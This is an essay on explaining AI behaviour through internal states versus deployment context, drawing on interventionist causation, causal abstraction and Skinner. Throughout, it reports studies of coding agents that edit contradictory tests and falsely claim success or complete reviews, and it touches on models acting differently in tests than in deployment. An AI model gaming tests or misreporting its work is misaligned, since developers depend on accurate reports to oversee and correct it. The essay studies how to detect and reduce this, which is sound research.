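# Inner states or deployment context: how to state what AI systems do

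## Two ways to state what an AI system does

A behavioural regularity is a generalisation about what a system does, of the form "under condition C, the system does B at rate r". For AI systems that run on language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, an *internal statement* is one whose condition is a state inside the model that arises shortly before the output. In a *relational statement*, the condition is the system's relation to its surroundings: its task, users, tools, overseers and stakes. Developers and regulators need such generalisations most when a company has put a model to a new use or replaced it with a newer one. It is not obvious which kind of statement is then more likely to remain true, or which gives people a better means of changing the behaviour.

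Suppose a developer asks a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs over many steps on its own, to make a piece of software pass its tests. Two of the tests contradict each other, so no change to the software can pass both. After a dozen failed attempts, the agent rewrites one of the tests so that the software passes, and reports that it has fixed the bug. The developer reads the report but not the record of the run, and moves on.

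An internal statement of this behaviour would be that the model cheats and claims success at rate r when it is in a state that marks the task as going badly. A relational statement would be that the agent claims success at rate r when the task is impossible and nobody will check the result. Both can be true of the same run, but they give a developer different things to watch and change.

### The false report from outside

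Researchers have measured versions of this behaviour without looking inside any model. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) is a set of coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating. The leading models of 2025 cheated on it often, and stronger models generally cheated more.

An agent can cheat, however, and still report its work truthfully. In *Truthgate* (2026), a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, worked on impossible repairs to small programs. In nine of the twelve runs where no rule forbade editing the contradictory test, the agent edited it, declared the job done and openly said what it had done. *MCAIR* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) separates cheating from false reporting by giving each run two yes-or-no values. φ_exec is 1 if the record of the run shows that the agent completed the task as required, and φ_report is 1 if the final report claims or strongly implies that it did. The report overstates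 the work when φ_exec < φ_report, so an agent that takes a shortcut and discloses it has not overstated its work. Applying this definition does not require deciding whether the agent meant to deceive.

"Impossible task" is also too narrow a condition. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files that fitted comfortably within what each model could take in at once. Agents skipped at least one file in 67.9% of runs, and in 80.4% of those runs they either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. The other condition in the relational statement, that the result goes unread, has weaker support. Xu and colleagues give users' reliance on final reports as a reason for concern but did not measure it. Smyth and colleagues mainly compared models, scenarios and the use of helper agents,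 not the likelihood that anyone would check. It is also unclear how an unread result would influence an agent. During a run, it can do so only if something in the model's input suggests that nobody will look. Otherwise the influence must come from training, if graders rewarded work that merely looked finished.

The rate r needs as much care as the condition. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so r is a proportion over repeated runs, and a small sample gives only a rough estimate of it. The agent in *Truthgate* hid no failure in 36 runs where the task was impossible. If runs are independent, the chance of seeing no case in 36 is (1 − r)³⁶, which falls to 5% when r is about 0.08. The result is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%.

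These studies' percentages also have different denominators, so they can't be ranked against each other. The 80.4% above is a share of incomplete reviews and comes to about 55% of all runs. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 real coding sessions, but the 22.58% it reports for inaccurate self-reporting is a share of only the episodes in which a developer visibly objected to the agent's work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), overstated success accounts for 69.3% of the unfaithful claims. In one case, an agent raised a search limit from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh and see all the findings, but the interface still requested 100.

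### The same behaviour from inside

A language model reads and writes text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Its *weights* are numbers, often billions of them, that are set during training and stay fixed while people use the model. *Fine-tuning* changes the weights by training the model further on a smaller set of examples. For each input, the model computes more numbers, called *activations*, layer by layer, and uses those from the last layer to calculate a probability for every possible next token. Activations change with the input, even within a single conversation.

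The deployment context reaches the model as input: the user's request, tool outputs, and the *system prompt*, a block of instructions the developer places before the conversation. A context that changes what the model writes must therefore change its activations first, so finding an inner state behind a behaviour does not refute a relational statement about it. The choice between a statement about the inner state and a relational one depends on which generalises better.

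A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads a property off the activations. Xu and colleagues label runs as faithful or overstated, collect a vector of activations z from each, and fit a vector w and a constant b so that

p = σ(w·z + b)

comes out high for overstated runs and low for faithful ones, where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A common score for a probe is the AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one: 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Steering* alters the activations while the model runs. It replaces a vector h with

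h′ = h + αv

where v is a chosen direction and α sets the strength. A negative α subtracts the direction.

Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, applied these ideas to a case close to the developer's contradictory tests. They had models write short stories about fifty everyday jobs, from tuning a piano to merging code, some going well and some badly. The stories contained no cheating, and the instructions forbade emotional words and any explicit statement of how the job was going. They subtracted the average activations for stories where the job went well from those for stories where it went badly, and called the resulting direction "task badness". When Qwen3.6-27B worked on an impossible coding task, the component along this direction rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the activation vector's length over the ten turns before the agent first edited a test. In runs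 without cheating, it rose by 0.2 percentage points. The size of the rise separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.77. No fixed level could be used this way, because 73% of the runs without cheating at some point reached the level at which other runs began cheating.

On a task where the unsteered agent cheated 97% of the time, subtracting task badness at α = −0.25 reduced cheating to 39%, while subtracting a "desperation" direction reduced it only to 64%. At α = −0.5 the cheating stopped, but in 13 of 20 runs the agent repeatedly reported a failing test as passed. The effective doses were about ten times the natural rise in task badness, so ordinary variation in task badness probably explains only part of ordinary cheating, as Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues acknowledge.

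### Three distinctions behind the word "level"

Describing the choice between internal and relational statements as a choice between low and high levels treats three distinctions as one: whether the condition is inside or outside the model, near to or far from the behaviour in the causal chain, and fine or coarse. The vocabulary of levels comes largely from the neuroscientist David Marr, who separated the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) applies his scheme to language models.

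*Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a cause's location, inside or outside the software, does not determine how close it is to the outcome. Debris covers the camera of a self-driving car, and the software reads a 20 km/h sign as 50 km/h. The car speeds, hits an unseen bump and crashes into a wall. The misreading happens inside the software. The debris and the bump are both outside it, but the debris comes before the misreading, while the bump comes after it and closer to the crash. The bump would have been there however the software had read the sign.

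An inner state can also precede the behaviour by several steps. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, gave an agent tasks with broken tools or missing files and predicted from its activations whether it would admit the failure or fabricate a result. The prediction was no worse without the last seven steps before the decisive one (AUROC 0.904) than with them (0.894).

The grain of a condition is how much detail it includes. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that highly specific physical states, such as exact neural states of a brain, are too fine to serve as the variables that control human actions. A complete list of activations may be too fine as well, because it will hardly ever recur. Inner states can also be coarse, such as "desperate", and a context can be as fine as an exact string of words. Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific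 Inquiry*, recall that researchers got better answers to mathematical problems by adding "let's think step by step" to the prompt. They also note that small changes of wording can drastically shift performance, so a relational statement has to specify how much of the wording belongs to its condition.

| Condition for the agent's false report | Location | Distance | Grain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is "desperate" as it writes the report | Inside | Near | Coarse |
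| The exact activations at one layer as it writes the report | Inside | Near | Fine |
| A general sense of failure, seven steps earlier | Inside | Far | Coarse |
| The task is impossible | Outside | Far | Coarse |
| The system prompt contains one particular sentence | Outside | Far | Fine |
| The last tool output was one particular error message | Outside | Near | Fine |

The objection that a statement is too coarse or too detailed is therefore separate from any objection to whether it refers to conditions inside or outside the system. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that there is no single correct way to divide a network into parts, and that researchers should judge a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. The same standard suits the choice between inner and outer conditions.

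### Who makes which kind of statement

Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside networks, mostly make internal statements, while evaluators and people who write up incidents mostly make relational ones. This is partly because they have different access to models. Fischl-Lanzoni, Li, Xu and their colleagues all worked on models whose weights anyone can download, whereas Smyth and colleagues could test eight proprietary models through the companies' own tools. The two groups also study different things. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes a model, the network that returns probabilities for the next token, from a system, the software that contains it. Interpretability researchers explain models, while capability evaluations typically measure systems.

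The choice between the two also depends partly on conviction. Holtzman and Tan hold that studying models through their ordinary inputs and outputs has led to more discoveries than examining their internals. Williams and colleagues think this contrast is misleading, because interpretability researchers also learn what an inner component does by altering it and observing the model's behaviour. (Psychology had a similar dispute, in which B. F. Skinner emphasised outer conditions and Jerry Fodor inner ones.) Logs do have limits, since the conversation did not show the cause of 48.17% of the inaccurate self-reports that Tang and colleagues collected.

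### Four questions for each case

A regularity may have to hold for the same model in a new setting, or for a new model in the same setting. Internal statements have held in some new settings but not others. Subtracting task badness from Gemma-4-31B lowered its cheating on an impossible coding task from 42% to 20%, but had no effect in a business assignment where the model could open a competitor's file and the instructions left it unclear whether doing so was wrong. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026), directions from coding runs also reduced cheating on tasks in ordinary language. The relational statement has carried over at least once. In *RUIBench* (2026), coding agents controlled robots. Claude Code ended 82.1% of its failed episodes by claiming completion and Codex ended 70.9% that way, usually without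 looking at the scene again.

Internal statements are especially hard to carry over to a new model because its activations do not share a coordinate system with the old model's. Researchers cannot assume that a direction from one will mean anything in the other, and Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues built a new direction for each of three models. At most, the recipe for building the direction carries over. In GPT-OSS-20B, it produced a direction that marked failing runs but did not separate those that ended in cheating from honest failures. A relational statement can be applied to a new model without rewording, though the rate may differ. In the file-review study, the share of incomplete reviews that misled the reader ranged from 59% to 96% across the twelve models.

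Zhang, Zhang and Sun (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework for AI Agent Behavior*, propose changing the setting to test where a behaviour comes from. They suspect the model's underlying make-up if the behaviour persists across prompts, roles and objectives, and the context if it shifts with them. The rule is a reasonable first guess, but it cannot be used to choose between the two kinds of statement, because task badness rises as failures pile up. Behaviour that depends on task badness will therefore shift with the context even though it also has an inner condition worth stating.

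People also want to use regularities for both prediction and intervention, and success at one does not guarantee success at the other. In GPT-OSS-20B, task badness did not distinguish future cheats from honest failures, yet subtracting it cut cheating from 18.7% to 4.0%. A regularity may also support prediction but not intervention. *Claim Laundering* (2026) reports that probes recover evidence of a failed action from a model's activations better than the model's own score reflects it, but cautions that reading a fact off the activations does not show how the model uses it. Under interventionist theories of causation, which define a cause by what would follow from changing it, a successful probe is not enough to establish a cause.

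The best predictor of a behavior may be internal even when the best way to control it is a change of context. Xu and colleagues used a probe to monitor an agent's activations and, when its risk score passed a threshold, inserted a written request that the agent check its claims against the record of the run. This combination reduced overstated reports by 40.6% on average. Meek and colleagues found that a written list of principles against cheating worked well as an alternative to steering, although they expect written instructions to become less effective over very long runs.

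Two kinds of change and two uses give four questions, which apply equally to internal and relational statements:

1. Does the statement predict what the same model does in a new setting?
2. Does it predict what a new model does in the same setting?
3. Does changing the stated condition still change the behaviour when the same model is in a new setting?
4. Does changing that condition still change the behaviour of a new model in the same setting?

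## What theories of causal explanation say about the choice

Two of the four questions are about what happens to a behaviour when someone changes the stated condition. According to *interventionism*, the dominant account of causal explanation in the philosophy of science, the answer also determines whether the condition is a cause. The theory treats causes inside and outside a system alike, so it does not favour statements about inner states or statements about deployment context from the start. Most of the dispute is about the further criteria philosophers use to compare true causal claims.

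### Interventionism

In *Explanatory autonomy*, the philosopher James Woodward (2018) defines causation as a relation between variables, which are anything that can take at least two values. X causes Y in background circumstances B if and only if some intervention that changed the value of X in B would also change Y. An intervention on X must affect Y only through X, if it affects Y at all. This requirement separates causes from correlates. Smoking causes both yellow fingers and lung cancer, so yellow fingers predict cancer, but bleaching the fingers would not prevent the cancer.

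A probe reading may predict false reports even if the inner state it measures does not cause them. Yellow fingers predict cancer in this way, because smoking causes both. Steering can test whether the state is a cause, but it counts as an intervention on that state only if it leaves everything else that affects the report unchanged, which is doubtful when the steering is strong. Changing the context has the same problem. A developer who adds "nobody will read this report" to a prompt to test the effect of oversight also makes the prompt longer and stranger, which may itself affect the report.

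Woodward states his criterion for deterministic systems, but it extends to systems involving chance, where a cause changes the probability distribution of its effect. *Downward Causation and Levels* adds that the same stable distribution must follow whenever the cause takes a given value, across some range of circumstances. The condition in a behavioural regularity is therefore a cause if setting it would change the rate r and r would then stay reasonably steady.

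Many conditions pass this test, because one intervention in one set of circumstances is enough. The impossibility of the task and the agent's inner state can both cause the same false report. Woodward therefore adds criteria for choosing between true causal claims. He thinks that whether a coarse or a detailed explanation better meets these criteria depends on the facts of each case.

### The pigeon and the right amount of detail

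Stephen Yablo imagines a pigeon trained to peck at targets of any shade of red and at no others. The pigeon sees a scarlet target and pecks. Yablo prefers to say that it pecked because the target was red, rather than because it was scarlet. He relies on the criterion of *proportionality*, which says that a cause should be just enough for its effect.

Both answers are true by Woodward's definition, since replacing the scarlet target with a blue one would have stopped the pecking. Woodward considers the scarlet claim worse because it omits that a maroon target would also have caused pecking. Proportionality comes in degrees, since a claim can omit more or less. When several true causal claims are about the same effect, his rule is that we should, other things being equal, prefer those that more fully represent how the effect depends on its causes.

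This rule allows extra detail as long as the whole pattern is still there. A table that lists every shade and shows whether the pigeon pecks at it contains all the information in the claim about red. Proportionality therefore permits coarse variables but doesn't require them. Woodward's earlier, stricter version required every difference in the cause to go with a difference in the effect. He dropped that requirement after Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober described a function that gives Y = 6 both when X = 3 and when X = 22. It would be absurd to deny that X = 3 caused Y = 6 merely because X = 22 would have had the same effect.

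An exact error message is probably too narrow a condition to explain the coding agent's false report, like "scarlet". The impossibility of the task seems closer to "red", although the file reviews suggest that it is also too narrow. Among the model's inner states, "desperate" may likewise be a specific form of a broader state. In the coding experiment described earlier, subtracting desperation reduced cheating less than subtracting task badness did.

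Proportionality does not, however, settle whether to cite the task or the inner state. *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* (Franklin-Hall, 2014) points out that the criterion applies straightforwardly only to variables that describe the same feature more or less specifically, as "scarlet" and "red" do. An impossible task and the state it triggers are distinct variables at different points in a causal chain. Proportionality can help determine how specifically to describe either one, but comparing them requires another criterion.

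### Too detailed or nearly vacuous

Franklin-Hall also argues that proportionality does not do what philosophers wanted it to do. Her first counterexample is a variable with only two values, scarlet and cyan. The pigeon pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so the variable fits the effect exactly and meets Woodward's earlier condition as well as "red or not red" does. One can construct a variable like this for almost any event by pairing a minutely detailed description of what happened with an equally detailed description of a case in which the event would not have occurred. For the coding agent, the two values would be complete transcripts, one ending in a false report and the other in an honest one.

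The natural repair is to require that the variable cover every way the effect could come about. Franklin-Hall objects that explanations this abstract suffer from "explanatory hypoxia", because they reveal so little about what happened. If the pigeon also pecks when someone feeds it, tickles its chin or stimulates its cerebellum with an electric current, the most complete cause is "a red target, or food, or tickling, or stimulation". Ecologists explain a shortage of rabbits by a rise in the number of foxes, without listing floods, hunters, rabbit influenza and earthquakes as alternatives.

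A third criterion, *stability*, favours causal relationships that continue to hold when background conditions change. These long disjunctions can meet it too if, as Franklin-Hall suggests, the conditions each part needs are written into the cause. A red target, for example, causes pecking only in the light, and food may do so only if the air carries its smell. With such conditions included, the cause becomes a list of every complete circumstance in which the pigeon would peck. This list fits the effect, covers every case and holds whatever else changes, but it explains almost nothing.

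Internal statements can come close to being vacuous in this way. Suppose researchers train a probe on runs that ended in false reports and call whatever it detects a "deceptive state". If they then explain a false report by the deceptive state, they are explaining it by something they picked out because it precedes false reports. The probe may still predict false reports well in a new setting, which would be worth knowing, but its name adds nothing to the prediction. A relational statement is just as empty if its condition is "situations that encourage overclaiming".

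Woodward and Thomas Blanchard each offer a reply. Woodward distinguishes several variables from several values of one variable. Two variables are distinct if every combination of their values is logically possible. For example, someone can show the pigeon a red or green target and independently choose whether to tickle it. A blindfold would stop colour from affecting pecking, but tickling would still affect it. A single variable for "red or tickled or fed" cannot represent this, so it omits dependencies that a model with three separate causes includes. Woodward's revised rule also deals with the scarlet–cyan variable, which omits maroon and green targets.

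Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, starts from the interventionist view that explanations are for identifying interventions that would have changed the outcome. The red explanation contains everything in the scarlet–cyan explanation and more, because changing a target to cyan is one way of making it not red. The disjunctive explanation omits something the red one includes, namely that changing the colour alone would have prevented this pecking. It leaves open the possibility that the pigeon pecked because of the food. One can therefore prefer "red" to "scarlet" without having to prefer the disjunction to "red".

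These replies deal with the pigeon example, but they rely on knowing which variables are distinct, and Woodward offers no general account of when to separate or merge variables. Variables outside a model are often easy to tell apart. For example, a developer can make a task impossible without changing who checks the result. This is harder inside a model, because subtracting a direction v from the activations also changes their component along any direction u that is not at right angles to v. If the directions for task badness and desperation overlap in this way, no one can steer with one while holding the other fixed without first removing the overlap.

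Franklin-Hall considers a more practical limit, taken from the philosopher John Campbell, which is to prefer variables that people can manipulate. Campbell uses it to defend psychological explanations of human action, because we can change what people do far more easily by talking to them than by altering their neurons. For AI systems, the preferred variables depend on who wants the explanation. Customers of a proprietary model can change only its context, while the company that runs it can also change its activations.

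### Stability, breadth and guidance

Stability is directly relevant to choosing between two points in a causal chain. Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2018), in *Stability, Breadth and Guidance*, argue that philosophers have used "stability" for two different virtues, *breadth* and *guidance*. One generalisation has more breadth than another if it holds in every background circumstance where the other does, and in additional ones. It has more guidance if it states a background condition that the other leaves out.

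Their example of breadth is that pregnancy sometimes causes thrombosis, which causes pulmonary embolisms. Smoking and birth control pills can also cause thrombosis, so "thrombosis causes embolisms" covers more patients, and is therefore broader, than "pregnancy causes embolisms". If A causes C only by causing B, and other things can also cause B, the link from B to C is typically broader than the link from A to C.

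This is the best philosophical argument for internal statements. The impossible task corresponds to pregnancy, the inner state to thrombosis and the false report to the embolism. If a missing file or a tight deadline can produce the same state, a statement about the state covers those cases too. But the argument fails if the task can also lead to the false report without producing the state. For example, an agent may have learned to end every coding job with "all tests now pass", whatever state it is in.

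The comparison with thrombosis also fails when a developer replaces the model. Blood clots in much the same way in every patient, but the link from an AI system's inner state to its report depends on the weights, which differ in a new model. The link from impossible tasks to false reports may remain after the replacement if developers trained both models with graders who rewarded work that looked finished. The internal statement could then hold across more settings and the relational statement across more models. Blanchard and colleagues note that comparisons of stability are easy when one range of circumstances contains the other, and may be impossible when the ranges only partly overlap. Here they would only partly overlap, so which statement is more stable depends on the change someone is worried about.

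A causal statement can give better guidance by being more specific. High levels of low-density cholesterol cause heart disease, while high levels of high-density cholesterol are mostly harmless. "High cholesterol causes heart disease" and "high low-density cholesterol causes heart disease" hold in exactly the same patients, but only the second excludes the harmless kind. Similarly, the relational statement "agents make false reports on impossible tasks" becomes more useful with the words "when the instructions offer no way to report failure", if that is the condition that matters. An internal statement that holds only for coding work should also include that limit.

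A generalisation can also be made broader by describing its effect more broadly. Blanchard and colleagues imagine a gene that leads people to take risks. "The gene causes bungee-jumping" fails for anyone who cannot afford the sport or lives far from a site, while "the gene causes risk-taking" still holds. The steered agents described earlier stopped editing tests but still reported a failing test as passed, which suggests that "misrepresents the result" may be a broader effect than "edits the test".

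### Conditional irrelevance and the screening-off argument

One variable sometimes makes the details beneath it unnecessary. The pressure of a gas in a container depends on the motions of its molecules. Once the temperature is fixed, though, further differences in those motions make almost no difference to the pressure. In Woodward's terms, a set of variables Y is *conditionally irrelevant* to an effect E, given another set X, if three things hold:

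- interventions on X can change E;
- interventions on Y can change E;
- once X has a fixed value, interventions on Y that are consistent with that value leave E unchanged.

This standard is hard for a coarse inner state to meet. Many activation patterns may count as "desperate", and the label can explain behaviour the way temperature does only if almost all of them lead to about the same rate of false reports. If some patterns lead to false reports and others to requests for help, "desperate" is more like total cholesterol, and steering towards it will have different effects depending on which pattern the steering produces.

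Conditional irrelevance also seems to provide an argument against relational statements altogether. Let W be a model's weights, T all the tokens in its input, O its next token, and D any fact about the deployment, such as whether the user will read the report. With the software's settings fixed, the computer works out the distribution of O from W and T alone. So

P(O | T, W, D) = P(O | T, W).

The tokens and weights *screen off* the deployment, meaning that once they are fixed, nothing else about the surroundings can change the output distribution. Statements about how the system relates to its surroundings then seem to add nothing to the explanation, because everything the surroundings contribute is already in the input.

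The equation is correct, and it confirms that an unread report can influence the agent only through its input or its training. But the argument does not favour internal statements. It does not rule out conditions about the wording of the request or the output of a tool, because both are among the tokens. If nobody steers the model, the weights and tokens also determine its activations H, so P(O | T, W, H) = P(O | T, W). In that case, once the tokens and weights are known, neither inner states nor surroundings help predict a single output. But steering can change H and thereby O while the tokens and weights stay the same, which no change in D can do. Woodward defines conditional irrelevance in terms of interventions, so given the tokens and weights, the surroundings are irrelevant to a single output but the activations are not.

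A developer usually wants to predict a rate over many uses, which is a different effect. If B is a false report and t stands for a complete record of the agent's work up to that report, then

r(D) = Σₜ P(t | D) · P(B | t, W).

The screening-off argument concerns the second factor, where the record is already fixed. The deployment appears in the first factor because it determines which requests arrive, which tests contradict each other and what the tools return after each step. As Woodward notes, a variable that is conditionally irrelevant to one effect may be relevant to another. Given the input, the deployment is irrelevant to the next token, but it is highly relevant to the proportion of runs that end in a false report. The equation also keeps W fixed, so it does not show what a new model will do.

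Another objection is practical, and rests on Woodward's distinction between an explanation that someone has worked out and one that could only be derived in principle. In the mid-1950s, Richard Feynman said he did not understand why superconductivity occurred, although he had helped create the theory that describes the electrons involved. John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer won a Nobel Prize for showing what superconductivity depends on. A company that holds a model's weights is slightly better placed than Feynman was, because it can compute the model's output distribution for any input it has. But it still does not know which features of the input matter, or which inputs a new deployment will bring.

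Internal statements would have better support if the deployment D made no difference to the behaviour B once we knew a coarse inner state S, such as "the task is going badly". That is, P(B | S, D) = P(B | S). The rate of B given S measured in one deployment would then hold in the next. The way language models work does not guarantee this, because S summarises only part of the activations and the rest may carry other information about the deployment, so it has to be tested for each state. There is already some reason to doubt it for task badness, since subtracting that state did nothing in the business assignment.

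### The coding agent with invented numbers

Suppose that the stronger claim is true of a coding agent. When the agent is in a certain inner state, it misreports its work with probability 0.5, and otherwise with probability 0.05. An impossible task triggers the state with probability 0.8 in deployment A and 0.3 in deployment B, perhaps because B's instructions tell the agent that it may give up. The misreporting rates on impossible tasks are then

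A: 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.41

B: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.185

The relational statement "on impossible tasks, the agent misreports at rate 0.41" is true in deployment A but false in deployment B, while the internal statement is true in both. If half of the impossible tasks come from each deployment, pooling the data gives a rate of about 0.30, which is wrong for both. Adding "in deployment A" makes the relational statement correct but restricts it to one deployment.

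If q is the probability that an impossible task triggers the state, the misreport rate in any deployment is 0.05 + 0.45q. If the developer moves the agent to deployment C and a probe finds the state in 60% of runs on impossible tasks, the predicted rate is 0.32. This prediction requires q as well as the internal statement, and q is itself the rate in a relational statement, "on impossible tasks in C, the state arises at rate 0.6". Measuring q means running the agent in C, where the developer could also count the misreports directly. Predicting the rate from the state is therefore worthwhile only if reading a probe is easier than checking reports against the record of the work, or if misreports are so rare that a direct count would need far more runs.

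Probes also make mistakes, which weakens the advantage. Suppose the probe detects the state in 90% of the runs that have it and raises a false alarm in 10% of the others, and its errors are unrelated to whether the agent goes on to misreport. The misreporting rate among flagged runs is then 0.49 in A and 0.41 in B. The rate that the developer can use therefore differs between the deployments, even though the underlying regularity is the same, because a larger share of the alarms in B are false.

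Now the developer updates the model. After the update, the agent misreports on 41% of impossible tasks whether or not it is in the old state. The rate in A is still 41%, so the relational statement about A is still true, but the internal statement is now false. The rate in B, however, has risen from 18.5% to 41%. A team that tested the new model only in A would conclude that nothing had changed.

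The update could instead have moved the link to a different state. Impossible tasks trigger this state just as often as they triggered the old one, and it occurs independently of the old one. The rates in A and B would then both still hold. In either case, steering against the old state no longer works.

| Misreporting on impossible tasks | Old model | Update removes the link | Update moves the link to another state |
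|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment A | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Deployment B | 0.185 | 0.41 | 0.185 |
| Deployment A, with steering that removes the old state | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

A relational remedy can also fail. In the old model, copying B's instructions into A might lower the trigger probability to 0.3 and the misreporting rate to 0.185. If the update removes the link between the inner state and misreporting, the same instructions no longer reduce misreporting, because they worked by preventing that state. An unchanged misreporting rate in A is therefore poor evidence that changing the context still works, even though both the rate and the remedy are relational.

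### When a high-level model describes a network

The example assumed that the agent has a state through which the task affects the report. Interpretability researchers need a way to check such a claim against an actual network. In *Causal Abstraction* (2023), Atticus Geiger and colleagues propose a general theory for doing this. It compares a low-level causal model L, whose variables are the numbers the network computes, with a high-level model H that has only a few variables, such as "the task looks impossible", "the state is present" and "the agent claims success".

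*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning* (2026) gives a compact definition. An *alignment* divides the low-level variables into cells, one for each high-level variable Z and one for everything left over. For each Z, a map π_Z turns the values of its cell into a value of Z, so that a block of activations might translate into "present" or "absent". H is a *constructive causal abstraction* of L if the two models agree after every corresponding pair of interventions:

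τ(Solve(L after intervention I)) = Solve(H after intervention ω(I)).

Here "Solve" computes the values of all the variables, τ translates low-level values into high-level ones, and ω translates interventions. Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same values as translating the intervention and then applying it to the high-level model.

To test the coding example, researchers could take the activations in the "state" cell from a run with the state, insert them into a run without it, and let the network continue. H predicts how the output will change. Because the output varies by chance, the natural quantity to compare is the probability that the network assigns to a claim of success. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) allows for imperfect agreement by calling an interpretation η-faithful if its output differs from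 the network's by less than η.

Franklin-Hall's two extremes reappear here. At one extreme, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations* observes that any circuit, meaning a part of a network that carries out some computation, is an interpretation of itself, which is true but not very useful. At the other, *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) treats a bare mapping from inputs to outputs as a causal model with two nodes, and counts it as an abstraction of the network. This second case matters for relational statements because it means that a regularity connecting features of the input with features of the output, and omitting everything between, can be a correct causal description of the network. Such a description leaves open only what would happen if someone altered the activations.

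The definition also leaves researchers a lot of freedom in choosing the maps. Most assume that networks encode information linearly, so that a concept corresponds to a direction in the activations, as it did for task badness. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) points out that the definition doesn't require this, and that there is growing evidence of information encoded in other forms. Linear maps may therefore miss states that exist. But if researchers allow maps of any complexity, the test becomes trivial, because a network can then match almost any high-level model. A sufficiently flexible map can do the computing itself, so researchers may attribute states to the network that it doesn't have.

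*Parasite Features* (2026) reports that linear maps can also link causally unrelated features and so imitate a variable that a researcher has hypothesised. With a more expressive kind of map, the search could find a spurious pathway on which the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. Such a result shows that success on the inputs used to find a state is weak evidence for that state. The network may still represent the hypothesised variable in another form.

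The obvious remedy is to test the alignment on inputs not used in the search, preferably from another deployment. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) notes more generally that how well an abstraction generalises depends partly on the environments in which it was learned. Learning one that was sure to hold in every environment would take data from infinitely many. Internal statements therefore need evidence about deployments, just as relational ones do.

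Some conditions cannot be found inside a network at all, however good the maps are. Suppose an agent receives exactly the same tokens in a real deployment and in a perfect copy that its developers built as a test. Every activation has the same value in both, and so does every variable that a map could construct from the activations. "Is really deployed" is true in one case and false in the other, so it is not a variable of the network alone. "Looks like a real deployment" can be one. (Philosophers of mind have a parallel argument about whether the content of a thought depends on the thinker's surroundings.)

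The variables "looks like a real deployment" and "is really deployed" are distinct even if they always agree in practice. When researchers steer a model towards the first, they do not deploy it, and nobody will act on its output. A causal model can include the second only if its low-level variables cover the agent's surroundings, such as which computers its commands reach and who receives its report. The same is true of "the task is impossible" when nothing in the files or the test output shows it. If an AI model behaves differently in real deployments, it does so because some feature of the input usually differs between deployments and tests, and the difference in behaviour will disappear wherever testers copy that feature.

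## The same dispute in psychology and the philosophy of mind

Psychologists and philosophers of mind argued for much of the twentieth century over the same choice in explaining the behaviour of people and other animals. Behaviourists wanted laws that connect behaviour to the environment, while the cognitive psychologists who came after them wanted laws about what happens in the head. Philosophers then asked whether mental states are entirely in the head. Knowing that it is raining, for example, seems to require actual rain as well as something in the thinker's head.

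### Skinner and the glass of water

B. F. Skinner (1953), in *Science and Human Behavior*, asks how likely a man is to drink a glass of water that someone has put in front of him. An experimenter can raise the probability by withholding water beforehand, heating the room until the man sweats, or salting his food. Making him drink a great deal first brings it close to zero. "He drinks because he is thirsty" adds a link in the middle, which gives a chain of three:

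1. an operation on the organism from outside, such as withholding water;
2. an inner condition, such as thirst;
3. a kind of behaviour, such as drinking.

Skinner didn't deny that the second link, thirst, exists. He granted that independent information about it would be a better basis for prediction than the deprivation, because thirst is present now and the deprivation might lie in the past. But he thought psychologists almost never had such information. Some inferred thirst from the drinking, so they couldn't use it to explain the drinking. Others inferred it from the lack of water, so they still needed to know about the lack of water.

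Skinner argues that the second link is useless for controlling behavior unless we can manipulate it. He wrote that psychologists could not directly alter an animal's neural processes at the right moment, and that they usually made an animal thirsty by withholding water or feeding it salt. The instruction "make it thirsty" is therefore no help until someone adds how to do it, and "withhold water" would have been enough on its own. Similarly, someone who says that a man stole a loaf because he was hungry still has to explain what made him hungry, and Skinner thinks those outer conditions would have explained the theft.

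He has a further argument that does not depend on the instruments of his day. Suppose deprivation D fixes thirst T, so that T = f(D), and thirst fixes drinking B, so that B = g(T). Then

B = g(f(D)),

and a law connects the first link directly to the third. Information about T may help us understand this law but cannot change it. Skinner allows one exception, which is a weak spot in the chain where one link does not lawfully determine the next.

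The algebra is right, but it doesn't make the outer law more useful. Skinner mentions at least four ways to make someone drink: deprivation, sweating, salt and loss of blood. Suppose we want to predict three behaviours, such as how much an animal drinks, how hard it works for water and how bitter a drink it will accept. We would need 4 × 3 = 12 direct laws, but only 4 + 3 = 7 laws that go through thirst. A fifth cause of thirst would add one law instead of three. However, the smaller set works only if thirst is one state. If salt and deprivation lead to different behaviour even at the same level of "thirst", only the laws that go through thirst will be wrong.

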